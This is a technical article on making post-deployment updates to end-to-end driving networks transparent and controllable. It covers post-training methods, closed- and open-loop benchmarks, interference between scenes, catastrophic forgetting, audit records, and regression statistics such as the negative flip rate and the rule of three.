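# Transparent and Controllable Updates to End-to-End Driving Networks After Deployment

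## How end-to-end driving networks are built and updated

An end-to-end driving network is a jointly trained neural network that maps sensor data, usually camera images, to a planned path or to driving commands. In *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, a survey of more than 250 papers, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) trace the idea to ALVINN, a 1988 system in which a simple network turned input from a camera and a laser range finder into steering. Later networks plan several seconds ahead in city traffic. When a car in service handles a situation badly, its developer can train the network further on that kind of situation and send the updated version to the whole fleet. Engineers call a saved version of a network a checkpoint, and they compare any update with the deployed checkpoint, the one now in the cars.

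### From cameras to a path

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb at a junction as a car approaches. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniAD, a single jointly trained network whose modules still have recognisable jobs, which makes it convenient for following how a network handles this scene. A later survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), treats UniAD as a conceptual turning point for the field.

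Perception starts with a feature extractor, which processes the camera images, and an encoder, which rearranges the result into a grid that represents the road from above. A tracking module then searches the grid for road users and represents each one with a vector of numbers called a query. The pedestrian gets a query when she first appears and keeps it from frame to frame. A mapping module does much the same for lanes, dividers and crossings. For prediction, a motion module uses these queries to produce several possible future paths for each road user, including the car. It does this for all of them at once because what one does affects the others. An occupancy module estimates which grid cells will be occupied at each future time step, and by whom. The planner combines the car's own query with a navigation command (left, right or straight on), uses the grid again, and outputs a series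 of waypoints. If the waypoints bunch together before the crossing, the car slows down. A final optimisation step, which runs during driving but not during training, shifts the waypoints away from cells predicted to be occupied.

These modules pass each other queries and grid features, where an older system would pass a list of boxes. Such internal numbers are called a latent representation, and they can carry more information than the modules' visible outputs. Hu and colleagues mention a case in which the tracking module failed to detect objects but the planned path stayed reasonable, presumably because the planner could still draw on the grid. This can protect a pedestrian the tracker misses, but it makes the plan harder to explain, because the tracker's output doesn't show whether the planner had information about her or used it.

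The other modules lowered UniAD's collision rate on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. With planning alone, the average rate was 0.773%. Adding tracking, mapping and motion forecasting lowered it only to 0.717%, and adding the occupancy module lowered it further to 0.430%. Hu and colleagues trained the perception modules for six epochs (passes through the data) and then the whole network for 20, an order they found more stable.

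### Pipelines, joint networks and language models

In a modular pipeline, developers build perception, prediction and planning separately, and each module passes the next a result that people can read, such as a box around a pedestrian with a position and a speed. The planner is often a set of hand-written rules. If the car fails to brake, an engineer can check whether the box was there. Chen and colleagues say this design is easy to interpret, verify and debug, but they also describe its drawbacks. Developers tune the detector for detection accuracy and the planner for safety and comfort, so nobody optimises the whole system, and errors can compound from one module to the next.

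A network like UniAD trains perception and planning towards a common objective but loses the readable hand-over between them. During training, the error in the final path is used to adjust the perception weights, so the network can come to favour features that help planning even where they do little for detection. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture*, the roadmap of an open-source driving project, describes an intermediate design in which perception and planning are both neural networks, but the perception network must produce outputs that meet the planner's stated requirements. Autoware expects this interface to make debugging and testing easier, but its version 2.0.0 contains no such system and still runs a rule-based pipeline by default.

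A vision-language-action model combines image-processing layers with a large language model. It accepts text instructions and decodes its internal features into a path, optionally with a written explanation. It has no traffic-light or lane detector that an engineer could inspect to find out why it failed to brake, and Autoware lists debugging and validation among the open problems. The written explanation is of limited help because it is another output of the same network, and nothing in the design forces it to match the path. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) notes that NVIDIA penalises mismatches between explanation and action when it trains its Alpamayo-R1 model, which would be unnecessary if the design guaranteed that the two agreed.

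### Four families of post-training

These networks usually start with imitation. Developers train the network on recorded human driving to reduce the distance between its path and the human's. Yang and colleagues explain that this isn't enough, because a small drift within the lane can grow until the car leaves the road, and human recordings contain few examples of recovering from such a position. Two paths can also be equally far from the human's even though only one involves needless hard braking.

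Post-training is further training of a network that can already drive, whether before release or after deployment. Yang and colleagues write most of its methods in one form, as the minimisation of

L + λΩ

where L is the average error against some new training signal, Ω measures how far the network has moved from a reference such as its earlier self, and λ sets the price of moving. For a car already in service the second term deserves as much attention as the first. A large λ keeps the network close to its old driving and limits what the update can fix. Even then, the penalty usually works on averages and protects no particular scene, which leaves room for a correction to spread to scenes nobody meant to touch.

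The survey sorts methods by where the training signal comes from. In distillation, it comes from a teacher, which might be an expert planner or a larger model. The teacher is most useful for labelling situations that the network's own driving leads to, such as being half a metre too close to the crossing, because recordings of human driving rarely include them. In one such method, CRAFT, the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the network. The network improves by training on a reward, and a penalty for departing from the copy keeps it from drifting.

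Preference-based alignment trains the network on pairs of paths for the same scene, with one path in each pair marked as better. It raises the probability of the better path relative to the worse one, comparing both probabilities with those from the original network. *DriveDPO* (2025) combines similarity to human driving with a rule-based safety score to rule out humanlike but unsafe paths.

With reinforcement learning, the network proposes paths and a reward function scores them. Drive-R1 samples several answers for one scene and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Its reward combines the accuracy of the path, the choice of manoeuvre, a penalty for repetition and a check on formatting. This method can fail in rare cases. If every sampled path at the junction scores about the same, the update gets almost no signal, and a network that never proposes braking cannot learn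 to brake this way.

Test-time refinement is only loosely a form of post-training, because it changes no weights. Instead, a separate step picks or repairs the network's output before the car acts. ReflectDrive, for example, expresses a path as a sequence of discrete action codes, then searches for unsafe codes and replaces them. Yang and colleagues point out that picking among candidates can't produce a good result when all the candidates are poor.

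### The update cycle

An update begins with logs. If the car at the junction did not slow down and its driver hit the brake, that is a takeover, meaning a human driver overrode the system. Yang and colleagues count takeovers, near-misses and rule violations among the most useful data for post-training, ahead of ordinary driving. TakeAD, one method in their survey, turns takeovers into preference pairs.

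Developers then have to select the data, because most driving is uneventful. The paper behind a widely used benchmark, *NAVSIM* (2024), reports that on the unfiltered recordings, a dummy planner that held its speed and heading scored 79%, against 91% for the human drivers. The benchmark's developers removed scenes that the dummy handled well, along with scenes where the human's path scored badly, which often meant faulty labels. On the remaining scenes, the dummy scored 22% and the humans 95%. For the junction, selection means finding more scenes where pedestrians step out, and also some where a pedestrian stays at the kerb. Without the second kind, the network may learn to brake for everyone on the pavement.

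The developer next chooses which weights to train. Full fine-tuning lets all of them change, which gives the update the most freedom to fix the fault but also to disturb everything else. A developer can instead freeze part of the network. In two systems that Chen and colleagues describe, Implicit Affordances and GRI, the developers trained the image encoder first, froze it, and then trained only a small decision-making part by reinforcement learning. Another option is an adapter, a small set of added weights that the developer trains while the original network stays frozen. A common form is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Removing BA restores the old network exactly, which makes rollback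 easy. While BA is active, however, it takes part in the computation for every scene, so it can change how the car drives in any of them even though the original weights are frozen.

Replay changes the training data and can be combined with any of these choices. The developer mixes stored examples from earlier training into the new data to limit forgetting, which is the loss of abilities the network used to have. The mix would include ordinary junctions with no pedestrian and hard cases that earlier updates fixed.

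The new checkpoint is then tested against the deployed one in simulation and usually on test vehicles. The test should also measure speed, since a better path is no use if it arrives late. Yang and colleagues criticize many papers for not reporting how much computation their models need, and cite Alpamayo-R1 as one that does report its time from input to output, 99 milliseconds. If the checkpoint passes, the manufacturer sends it over the air (by wireless download), often to a small part of the fleet first. The developer then watches for new takeovers and near-misses, and can return the cars to the old checkpoint if these rise. Published research covers the parts of this cycle separately. Yang and colleagues find that most work uses takeover data once, as a fixed dataset for a single round of training, and that a systematic loop from failure to correction to retest is still missing.

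All of this is offline updating, meaning that the weights change in a data centre and every car that installs the update gets the same tested version. With learning on the vehicle, the weights would change in the car as it drives. Two initially identical cars could then brake differently for the same pedestrian, and no release test would have covered either version. Downloading an update wirelessly does not count as learning on the vehicle. Test-time refinement does not count either, because it runs in the car but does not change the weights.

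### Tests and scores

An open-loop test compares the network's planned paths with recorded driving, and the plans don't affect what happens next. If the network plans to brake a second late for a pedestrian at a junction, the next frame still comes from the recording, in which the human driver braked on time. In a closed-loop test, usually run in simulation, the network's actions determine what it encounters next, so the car that brakes late ends up closer to the pedestrian and the network has to respond from there.

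Displacement error, the standard open-loop measure, is the distance in metres between planned and recorded positions, either averaged over the path or taken at its end. It can be badly misleading. *NAVSIM* notes that a network with no perception, working only from the car's own motion, reached state-of-the-art displacement errors on nuScenes, where about three-quarters of the scenes involve driving straight. The error can also rise when a planner becomes safer. When Hu and colleagues switched on the step in UniAD that moves waypoints away from occupied cells, the error at three seconds rose from 1.76 to 1.81 metres while the collision rate fell from 1.39% to 1.05%.

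nuPlan, a planning benchmark built on recorded traffic, gives closed-loop driving a score from 0 to 1 that averages measures such as progress, comfort, speed-limit compliance and time to collision. The score drops to zero if the car is at fault in a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, leaves the drivable area, drives too far against traffic, or makes too little progress. In nuPlan's most demanding mode, other vehicles respond to the car but pedestrians still follow the recording, so the pedestrian at the junction would walk out at the same moment whatever the car did.

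NAVSIM's score has a similar shape, on a much shorter run:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC and DAC stand for avoiding at-fault collisions and staying on the drivable area. A zero in either cancels the rest of the score, which is a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort. In NAVSIM, the network plans once, a simulated controller follows that plan for four seconds, and other road users replay their recorded movements without reacting. *S2Planner* (2026), which uses the benchmark, therefore treats the score as a measure of one proposed path, not of longer driving among people who respond. The benchmark's developers found that the score tracks closed-loop results better than displacement error does. However, their comparison used 396 scenarios and planners that received perfect perception, so it provides little evidence about errors that begin in the cameras.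 A second version of the benchmark adds a stage with synthetic follow-up scenes. According to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), the scenes closest to where the first plan ended receive the most weight. These scenes exist before the test starts, so the car still doesn't drive through a continuous simulation.

The CARLA driving score, named after a simulator, runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of a route that the car completes with penalties for violations. Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark built on CARLA, reports this score and a success rate, which is the share of routes finished in time and without a violation. The two kinds of test can give very different impressions of the same method. The survey by Yang and colleagues lists DriveDPO with a score of 90.0 out of 100 on NAVSIM and a success rate of 30.62% on Bench2Drive. The gap between these figures isn't meaningful by itself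 because the scenes and scoring differ, but the NAVSIM score alone gives a poor idea of how often the method completes a drive successfully.

These headline figures are also averages, which can hold steady while individual scenes go from pass to fail. On NAVSIM, they have also become close together. EponaV2 and SpanVLA, two recent post-trained networks, score 90.4 and 90.3 on the original test, but 52.0 and 40.1 on navhard, a harder set that uses the two-stage version.

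## Why correcting one situation changes driving in others

A driving network uses the same weights in every scene, so a training step that makes it brake for one pedestrian also changes the calculation behind every other path it plans. As a result, individual scenes can go from pass to fail even when the average score holds steady. For a small step, engineers can use derivatives to estimate how far each of the other paths will move.

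### The effect of one training step

Let f(x) be the network's output in scene x. To keep it to a single number, take the distance in metres by which the car plans to hold back over the next two seconds, compared with keeping its speed. Let J(x) be the list of derivatives of that output with respect to every weight. Suppose a developer trains on another scene, x', where the loss is L. By the chain rule, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by

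Δw = −η J(x')ᵀ ∇L

where η is the learning rate and ∇L is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output in x'. For a small change in weights, the output in scene x moves by J(x)Δw. Putting the two together gives

Δf(x) ≈ −η J(x) J(x')ᵀ ∇L

The ∇L term measures how wrong the network was in the scene under correction. The product J(x)J(x')ᵀ measures how much the two scenes depend on the same weights in the same way. If that product is zero, the step does not change the output in scene x, to a first approximation. Otherwise the output changes, even though x is not in the training data.

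*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) gave the product its name. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) derives the same expression for classifiers, with an extra factor for converting scores into probabilities, and interprets the kernel as the network's measure of similarity between inputs. Two scenes that look unrelated to an engineer can therefore be similar by the network's measure. The approximation's error shrinks with the square of the learning rate. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) extends the derivation to reinforcement learning and suggests that the effects of training on rewards spread through the same kernel.

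### A network with two weights

Suppose earlier, frozen layers compute two features, and the output is a weighted sum of them. J(x) is then the pair of features. In one scene, with features (1, 0.5), a pedestrian steps off the kerb, and the car should hold back 0.5 m more than it does. In a second scene, with features (0.8, 0.6), a pedestrian waits at the kerb, and the car already drives correctly.

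The smallest weight change that produces the correction is a multiple of (1, 0.5). The multiplier is 0.5 / (1² + 0.5²) = 0.4, so the weights change by (0.4, 0.2). In the second scene, this adds 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 m. The correction therefore also makes the car hang back for someone who is standing still, by almost as much as for someone in the road.

Other weight changes make the same correction. The table compares three of them and adds a third scene, a parked van with features (0.6, 0.8).

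| Update | Change in the two weights | Length of the change | Pedestrian steps out | Pedestrian waits | Parked van |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.45 | +0.50 m | +0.44 m | +0.40 m |
| First weight only | (0.5, 0) | 0.50 | +0.50 m | +0.40 m | +0.30 m |
| Projected | (1.5, −2.0) | 2.50 | +0.50 m | 0 | −0.70 m |

A side effect can be useful. If the second scene were another junction where the car braked late, 0.44 m of extra caution would be most of the correction it needed, and the developer would call the side effect generalisation. Training on a few hundred pedestrians is worthwhile only because the effect spreads to pedestrians who aren't in the data. But the same term also carries the correction into scenes that call for a different response.

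### Catastrophic forgetting

Developers use replay to limit what researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Ordinary gradient descent does nothing to prevent it, since each step depends only on the current batch of data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that, for a simple model that mixes an old behaviour with a new one, the loss from supervised training on new data alone is lowest when the old behaviour has no weight. This holds even when the model can represent both behaviours perfectly.

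How much a network forgets depends on how the old and new data overlap. *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (Doan, Bennani and colleagues, 2020) defines forgetting as the sum of squared changes in the network's predictions on old test data. Assuming that the neural tangent kernel (NTK) stays constant, it shows that the risk of forgetting rises as the main feature directions of the two tasks line up. Forgetting also depends on how much of the new task the network still has to learn. A network that already handles the new task perfectly forgets nothing, because training doesn't change it.

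Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, turns this into an exact formula for frozen features and squared error. The old task's loss rises by

½ Δwᵀ Σ Δw

where Σ is the average of each old scene's features multiplied by themselves. If the waiting pedestrian is the only old scene, the rise is ½ × 0.44², or about 0.097. Störk's preprint has a single author and its tests are small, but the formula is easy to check, and it matched measured forgetting to machine precision on 160 random pairs of tasks.

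Störk also shows that overlap makes some loss unavoidable only where the two tasks require different outputs from the same features. The two pedestrians are a difficult case because their images may differ only in whether a foot is on the road, yet the car should brake for one and drive on for the other. If the frozen layers gave both scenes identical features, no setting of the later weights could produce the right output for both.

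### Gradient projection and its price

Orthogonal gradient descent tries to prevent the side effect. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, compute J(x) for a sample of old examples and store the results as perpendicular directions. At every later step, they subtract the part of the new gradient that lies along any stored direction. The remaining gradient still reduces the new loss and, to first order, leaves the outputs for the sampled examples unchanged. They store derivatives of the output rather than the loss because the loss derivative is close to zero for examples the network already gets right, which are the ones that need protecting.

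In the two-weight network, the stored direction is (0.8, 0.6). Subtracting the component along this direction from (1, 0.5) leaves (0.12, −0.16). The developer has to scale this up 12.5 times to recover the full half-metre correction, which gives the projected row of the table. The correction no longer changes the car's plan for the waiting pedestrian, but the weight change is more than five times as long as the smallest change that makes the same correction. The plan for the van, whose direction was not stored, is worse than before projection, because the car now plans to be 0.7 m further forward beside it.

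Storing the van as well would block the update completely, because two directions fill a two-weight space and the subtraction leaves nothing. *TRGP* (2022) describes this extreme case, in which the projected gradient is zero and the network learns nothing new. Real networks have far more weights than stored scenes, so some direction normally remains, but stored scenes can eventually use up every direction. In Störk's simulations, where each task used two of 24 directions, this happened at 12 tasks.

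Projection can't resolve a real conflict between an old task and a new one either. In one of Störk's tests, ordinary training raised the old task's loss by 13.94. Projection preserved the old task but left a loss of exactly 13.94 on the new one. This may still be the better result for a car in service. The developer is bound to test the scene the update was meant to fix and will see that the fault remains, but might not notice worse driving in an old scene until a car encounters it.

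*Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) adds that the method struggles when the tasks' inputs overlap heavily and that it rules out improvements to old tasks. Both are drawbacks for driving, where nearly every scene contains a road, lanes and other vehicles.

Projection reduced forgetting on simple images but did not eliminate it. Farajtabar and colleagues trained a small network on five versions of a digit-recognition task, one after another, each with the pixels shuffled differently. After the fifth, accuracy on the first was 79.5% with projection and 60.6% without it, while a network trained on all the data together reached 93.2%. They stored 200 gradients per task. Each gradient has one value per weight, so 200 gradients for a driving network with 100 million four-byte weights would take 80 gigabytes. The stored gradients also become less accurate as the weights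 change, because they were computed before the update began. Farajtabar and colleagues found that large learning rates weaken the protection for this reason.

### Why a small change in weights is no safeguard

Limiting how many weights an update changes, or how far they move, does not guarantee that its side effects will be small. In the table, changing one weight instead of two only reduces the side effect in the scene with the waiting pedestrian from 0.44 to 0.40 m, and the longest of the three weight changes is the only one that leaves that scene unaffected. The effect on a scene depends on the direction of the weight change relative to J(x) and on the size of J(x). The same update would change the output ten times as much in a scene with features ten times as large.

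In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small network on pictures of digits and clothing, trained it further on the digits alone, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Three measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting, and changes in the network's internal activations did no better. The KL divergence, which here measured how far the output probabilities had shifted on the digits, explained 96%. In the paper's language-model experiments, KL divergence on the new task explained 71%.

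They also examined reports that reinforcement learning changes only a few weights. In their setting, this sparsity came from bfloat16, a number format too coarse to record very small changes. With a finer format, the sparsity disappeared and the network performed just as well, so a count of changed weights may partly reflect rounding.

Later evidence on output shift is mixed. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across several language models. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, but calculated each from only six runs. A developer could reasonably monitor output shift during training, since measuring it requires no old data. But it is an average over the new scenes, so a low value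 doesn't show whether the network now fails in an old scene.

### Where the first-order account stops holding

The derivation covers one small step, but an update takes thousands of steps, and J(x) changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues prove that the kernel stays constant only in the limit of infinitely wide layers. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) notes that in a finite network the kernel can change as the network's notion of similarity evolves.

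Ren relies on a weaker assumption, that the ranking of which inputs a training example influences most stays fairly stable. This has some support in large models. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that a language model's kernel changes during fine-tuning but its directional structure stays much the same. Störk's results are less encouraging. In a shallow network, forgetting predicted from the starting weights correlated with measured forgetting at about 0.93 to 0.95, up to moderate step sizes, but in deeper networks the correlation fell to about 0.4. He makes the calculation exact by averaging the curvature of the old loss along the line from the old weights to the new ones, but this requires the new weights, so it can only explain an update after training, not predict it.

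Many planners score several candidate paths and drive the best one. When two scores are nearly tied, a small change in them can switch the planner from waiting to going. The first-order estimate may predict both scores well and still not show that the path will jump. It seems most useful for choosing which old scenes to test first, and much too weak to justify skipping the tests.

### Features that no specification describes

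In a jointly trained network, the planner uses a latent representation learned during training. Nobody specified what its values should mean or how much they may change, which gives an update a second way to affect driving in other situations.

Suppose the perception layers describe a pedestrian with two numbers, (1, 1). A detection layer adds the first number to twice the second, giving 3. The planner subtracts the second number from twice the first, giving 1. After an update to perception, the numbers are (1.2, 0.9). The detection layer still gets 3, so no detection test catches the change, but the planner now gets 1.5 even though its weights haven't changed. Some researchers try to repair such a mismatch with a stitching layer, a small trained mapping between the new representation and the old planner.

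The planner may also depend on something irrelevant to the driving decision. Chen and colleagues describe causal confusion, in which a network trained by imitation relies on false correlations between its inputs and the human's actions. For example, a planner might have learned to slow down in response to a shadow that often falls across crossings. If a better perception model filters out the shadow, the car may stop slowing down there, and the engineers won't have known that the planner relied on the shadow.

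Modular systems regress too. If a new detector places pedestrians 30 cm further away than the old one did, a hand-written planner will brake later for all of them. In *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) agree with Chen and colleagues that errors build up in modular designs but are easier to trace there.

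The readable interface lets engineers test the detector and planner separately. They can run both detectors on the same recordings, compare the boxes, and find the 30 cm difference. They can then feed the old boxes to the planner to confirm that it hasn't changed. These tests help developers look for the cause of a regression, but they can miss faults that appear only when the modules run together, and being able to run them doesn't show that modular systems regress less often. A network like UniAD also produces boxes, but its planner also takes the grid features as direct input, so the plan can change even when the boxes don't.

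### Small errors that lead to unfamiliar places

So far we have considered each scene separately. On the road, a small side effect of an update can lead the car into situations that neither the old training data nor the update covered. Chen and colleagues call the underlying problem covariate shift. Imitation learning treats each moment as an independent example, but in driving, each action affects what the car encounters next.

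In a 2010 analysis of imitation learning, Ross and Bagnell calculated how badly errors can compound. Suppose a network errs with probability ε at each step while it is somewhere a human driver would be. In the worst case, the first error puts it somewhere unfamiliar and every later step is wrong too. An error at the first of T steps then makes all T steps wrong, an error at the second makes T − 1 wrong, and so on, so the expected number of wrong steps is about εT²/2. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and the drive lasts 200 steps, that is about 2 wrong steps, compared with 0.02 if the network recovered immediately from every error.

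Most driving falls between these extremes, and where it falls depends on how well the network recovers. Suppose an update adds a drift of 5 cm away from the lane centre at every step. A network that removes a fifth of its existing offset each step will settle 25 cm off centre, which is probably safe. If the update also damaged that recovery, so that the existing offset instead grows by 5% each step, the car will be 1.65 m off centre after 20 steps. An update can easily damage recovery because its data may contain no off-centre driving. An open-loop test that always starts from the human's position would measure the same 5 cm drift for both networks.

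One remedy is to distill from a teacher that labels these off-course states. Chen and colleagues note that several driving systems have adopted a method of this kind, called DAgger. However, data collected with the deployed checkpoint covers only the states the car reaches under that checkpoint. An update that changes the driving also changes which states the car reaches, so the developer has to collect data again with the new version.

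## What an auditor needs to know about an update

Nobody can tell from a network's weights which scenes an update will affect, so an auditor, who might be a regulator, an outside assessor or an engineer from another team, depends on records and tests. An update is auditable if the auditor can trace its data, weights and versions, find a statement, written before training, of what it was allowed to change, link the reason for it to evidence about a failure, compare the updated network's behavior with that of the deployed checkpoint, and reverse the update. This list is an original synthesis of work on audit trails, software testing and robot governance, and has no official standing.

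### Five properties and their records

Suppose a developer has retrained its network to brake earlier for pedestrians who step out at junctions. To trace the update, the auditor needs a record of the training clips, the code and settings, the random seed, the checkpoint that training started from and the one it produced. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) recommends tying every candidate version to its data version, configuration and checkpoint. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds the data's source and who approved its use to this list, which would matter if some takeover clips were mislabeled. Vehicle regulations also require some of these records.

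A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes, lets the auditor confirm that the cars are running the file the developer tested. It doesn't show how the network drives. If the network kept learning on the vehicle, the hash would be out of date after the first change to the weights. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about robots that keep learning.

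The record of the permitted scope is a signed statement dated before training began. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), which uses Wayve's end-to-end system as its case study, includes a change impact analysis in every field update, and the statement could be part of that analysis. The statement might allow earlier braking once a pedestrian has left the kerb, and require planned paths everywhere else to stay within 20 cm of the deployed checkpoint's. Without the date, a developer could see the results and then claim that every side effect was intended. In the two-weight network, for example, the developer could describe the extra 0.44 m for a pedestrian who is only waiting as deliberate caution.

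Qin and colleagues propose a stricter system in which a robot may learn freely, but the operator must sign any expansion of its authority. A monitor outside the network checks each action against the signed limits. They built this system, but it guards against a robot exceeding its authority, which a car that starts braking late has not done.

The reason for an update should be traceable to a failure that somebody can reproduce. The record would include the takeover log, a rerun in which the deployed checkpoint fails in the same way, a diagnosis, and tests based on that diagnosis. The diagnosis matters because a network that stops late may have missed the pedestrian, or may have detected her and predicted that she would wait, and the two faults call for different training data. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) turns a failure into a family of simulated variants with the same root cause, and separates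 variants where the original mechanism recurs from those that only end in the same violation. Engineers can rerun the variants after an update to see whether the mechanism persists, weakens or disappears, but if the diagnosis was wrong, they will be testing for the wrong mechanism.

To measure an update's effects, the developer runs the old and new checkpoints on the same scenarios and keeps every individual result, because a summary can hide changes even within a single test. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), which concerns networks that predict how a scene will develop, describes a test run under four configurations. If one configuration starts to fail after an update and another starts to pass, the summary can stay the same.

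The record also has to state what counts as a pass. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) built 42 pairs of paths that matched on everything the original NAVSIM score counts, but with one path in each pair on the wrong side of the road. The wrong-way paths covered 8.8 m against the lane direction on average, yet the mean score difference was about 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1, because driving direction has no weight in that score. An update that taught a car to drive on the wrong side of the road could therefore show no regressions. After reinforcement learning, two planners did score higher while complying less with driving direction.

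To reverse an update, the developer needs a stored copy of the previous checkpoint and, ideally, the log of a drill in which test cars went back to it and drove as before. Restoring the weights may not be enough if the manufacturer has since changed something the old network relied on. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, lists sensor recalibration and controller updates among the changes that can undermine earlier safety evidence. A rollback also brings back the original fault, so the developer needs a plan for the junctions where the old network braked late.

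### Three meanings of transparency

People use "transparency" to mean at least three things. One is a record of what changed, as described above. A developer can produce a complete record without knowing why the car now drives differently.

An explanation of why behaviour changed is a causal claim. Suppose the developer says that the new checkpoint brakes earlier because its planner responds more strongly to a foot on the road. To support this, an engineer would have to alter the suspected cause inside the network and check that the braking changes with it. Some vision-language-action models produce written explanations of their decisions, but even accurate ones don't show the auditor why two versions differ, because each covers a single decision by one version.

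An explanation for drivers can leave out the mechanism but has to describe how the car's driving has changed. Drivers might read that the car now brakes earlier for pedestrians at junctions and may hesitate beside people waiting at the kerb. The hesitation is easy to leave out of a release note, but it is probably the more useful detail for a driver who learned when to take over while using the old version.

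The account also has to match the version in the car. *Silent Updates* (2026), which concerns undisclosed changes to AI services, warns that compliance documents may refer to a different version from the one users receive. A staged release could cause the same problem in a fleet if owners of identical cars read the same release note while their cars run different checkpoints.

### Control over weights and control over behaviour

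An adapter gives a developer full control over the weights but not over behaviour, because the developer cannot limit where the driving changes.

Staying close to the old weights does often help. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, updated text classifiers by training the old model on the old and new data together. They then averaged the two sets of weights:

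θ = α θ_old + (1 − α) θ_new

An α of 1 gives the old model and an α of 0 gives the new one. On three datasets, averaging the weights reduced the number of inputs that only the old model got right by up to a factor of three and kept the accuracy gain. This is good evidence for text classification, but the result is statistical. The averaged weights don't identify the inputs that still go wrong, so the developer has to test for them.

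Developers can also control behaviour without controlling weights. A fixed speed cap near crossings, enforced outside the network, would hold however the weights changed. But this works only for limits that engineers can write down and check reliably. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on a sound check of each action's effects. Recognising that a pedestrian is about to step out is hard to write as a rule, which is why developers use a network for it. In such cases, they can show control over behaviour only by comparing how the system drives before and after the update.

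### The negative flip rate

The standard measure for such a comparison comes from image classification. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, use the term negative flip for an image that the old model classifies correctly and the new one gets wrong. In driving, a negative flip, or regression, is a scenario that the deployed checkpoint passes and the updated one fails. A repair is the reverse. Over N scenarios, the negative flip rate is

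NFR = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[old passes scenario i and new fails it]

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false.

Better average accuracy does not bring this rate to zero. When Yan and colleagues replaced AlexNet, an early image classifier, with the much more accurate ResNet-152, about 3% of the images still flipped from right to wrong. *MUSCLE* (2024) applied the measure to language models and found more negative flips when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. If driving networks behave similarly, small routine updates should be checked as carefully as large ones.

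Suppose the developer tests its pedestrian update on 1,000 scenarios. The deployed checkpoint passes 900 of them and the new one passes 920. The new checkpoint fails 30 scenarios that the deployed one passed and passes 50 that it failed, so the negative flip rate is 3%. An auditor can't calculate this rate from the totals alone. The new checkpoint could fix at most the 100 scenarios that the deployed one failed, so the same rise from 900 to 920 could involve anywhere from 0 to 80 new failures.

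| Scenarios lost | Scenarios gained | Negative flip rate | Exact McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0% | 0.000002 |
| 30 | 50 | 3% | 0.033 |
| 80 | 100 | 8% | 0.16 |

The last column comes from McNemar's test, a 1947 method for paired yes-or-no results. It uses only the scenarios on which the two versions disagree, 80 in this example. If the update made no difference on balance, each disagreement would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that 80 tosses split at least as unevenly as 30 to 50:

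p = 2 × Σₖ₌₀³⁰ C(80, k) / 2⁸⁰ ≈ 0.033

Here C(80, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 80 disagreements. A standard test that ignored the pairing, treating the two totals as results from different scenarios, would give a p-value of about 0.12. The exact calculation is safer than the common chi-squared approximation. *NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that design scientific instruments, describes that approximation as unreliable when there are few disagreements. It also reports the counts beside the p-value, so readers can see how few cases a result rests on.

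The p-value of 0.033 is fairly good evidence that the update gains more scenarios than it loses. It does not show whether the 30 losses are acceptable, because the test lets a gain cancel a loss. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) develops a way to certify "no regression" that has the same limitation. The certificate means that the net loss is below a chosen tolerance, so the pedestrian update could receive one despite its 30 regressions.

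The method saves work by having people label only the inputs on which the old and new models disagree. If disagreements are rarer than the tolerance, nobody needs to label anything. This suits classifiers better than planners, because two checkpoints rarely plan exactly the same path. A driving developer would first have to decide how many centimetres count as a disagreement. Balachandran proposes a useful evidence record, with the tolerance, confidence level, verdict and results for each slice of traffic. An auditor of driving updates should also want the list of lost scenarios.

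### The rule of three

Suppose the test finds no regressions at all. If the true regression rate is r and the n scenarios are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test still allows at 95% confidence. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is

r ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if an update shows no regressions in 1,000 independent scenarios, its true regression rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If the fleet met 100,000 comparable situations a day, that rate would produce 300 regressions daily. To lower the limit to 1 in 100,000, the developer would need 300,000 independent scenarios without a regression.

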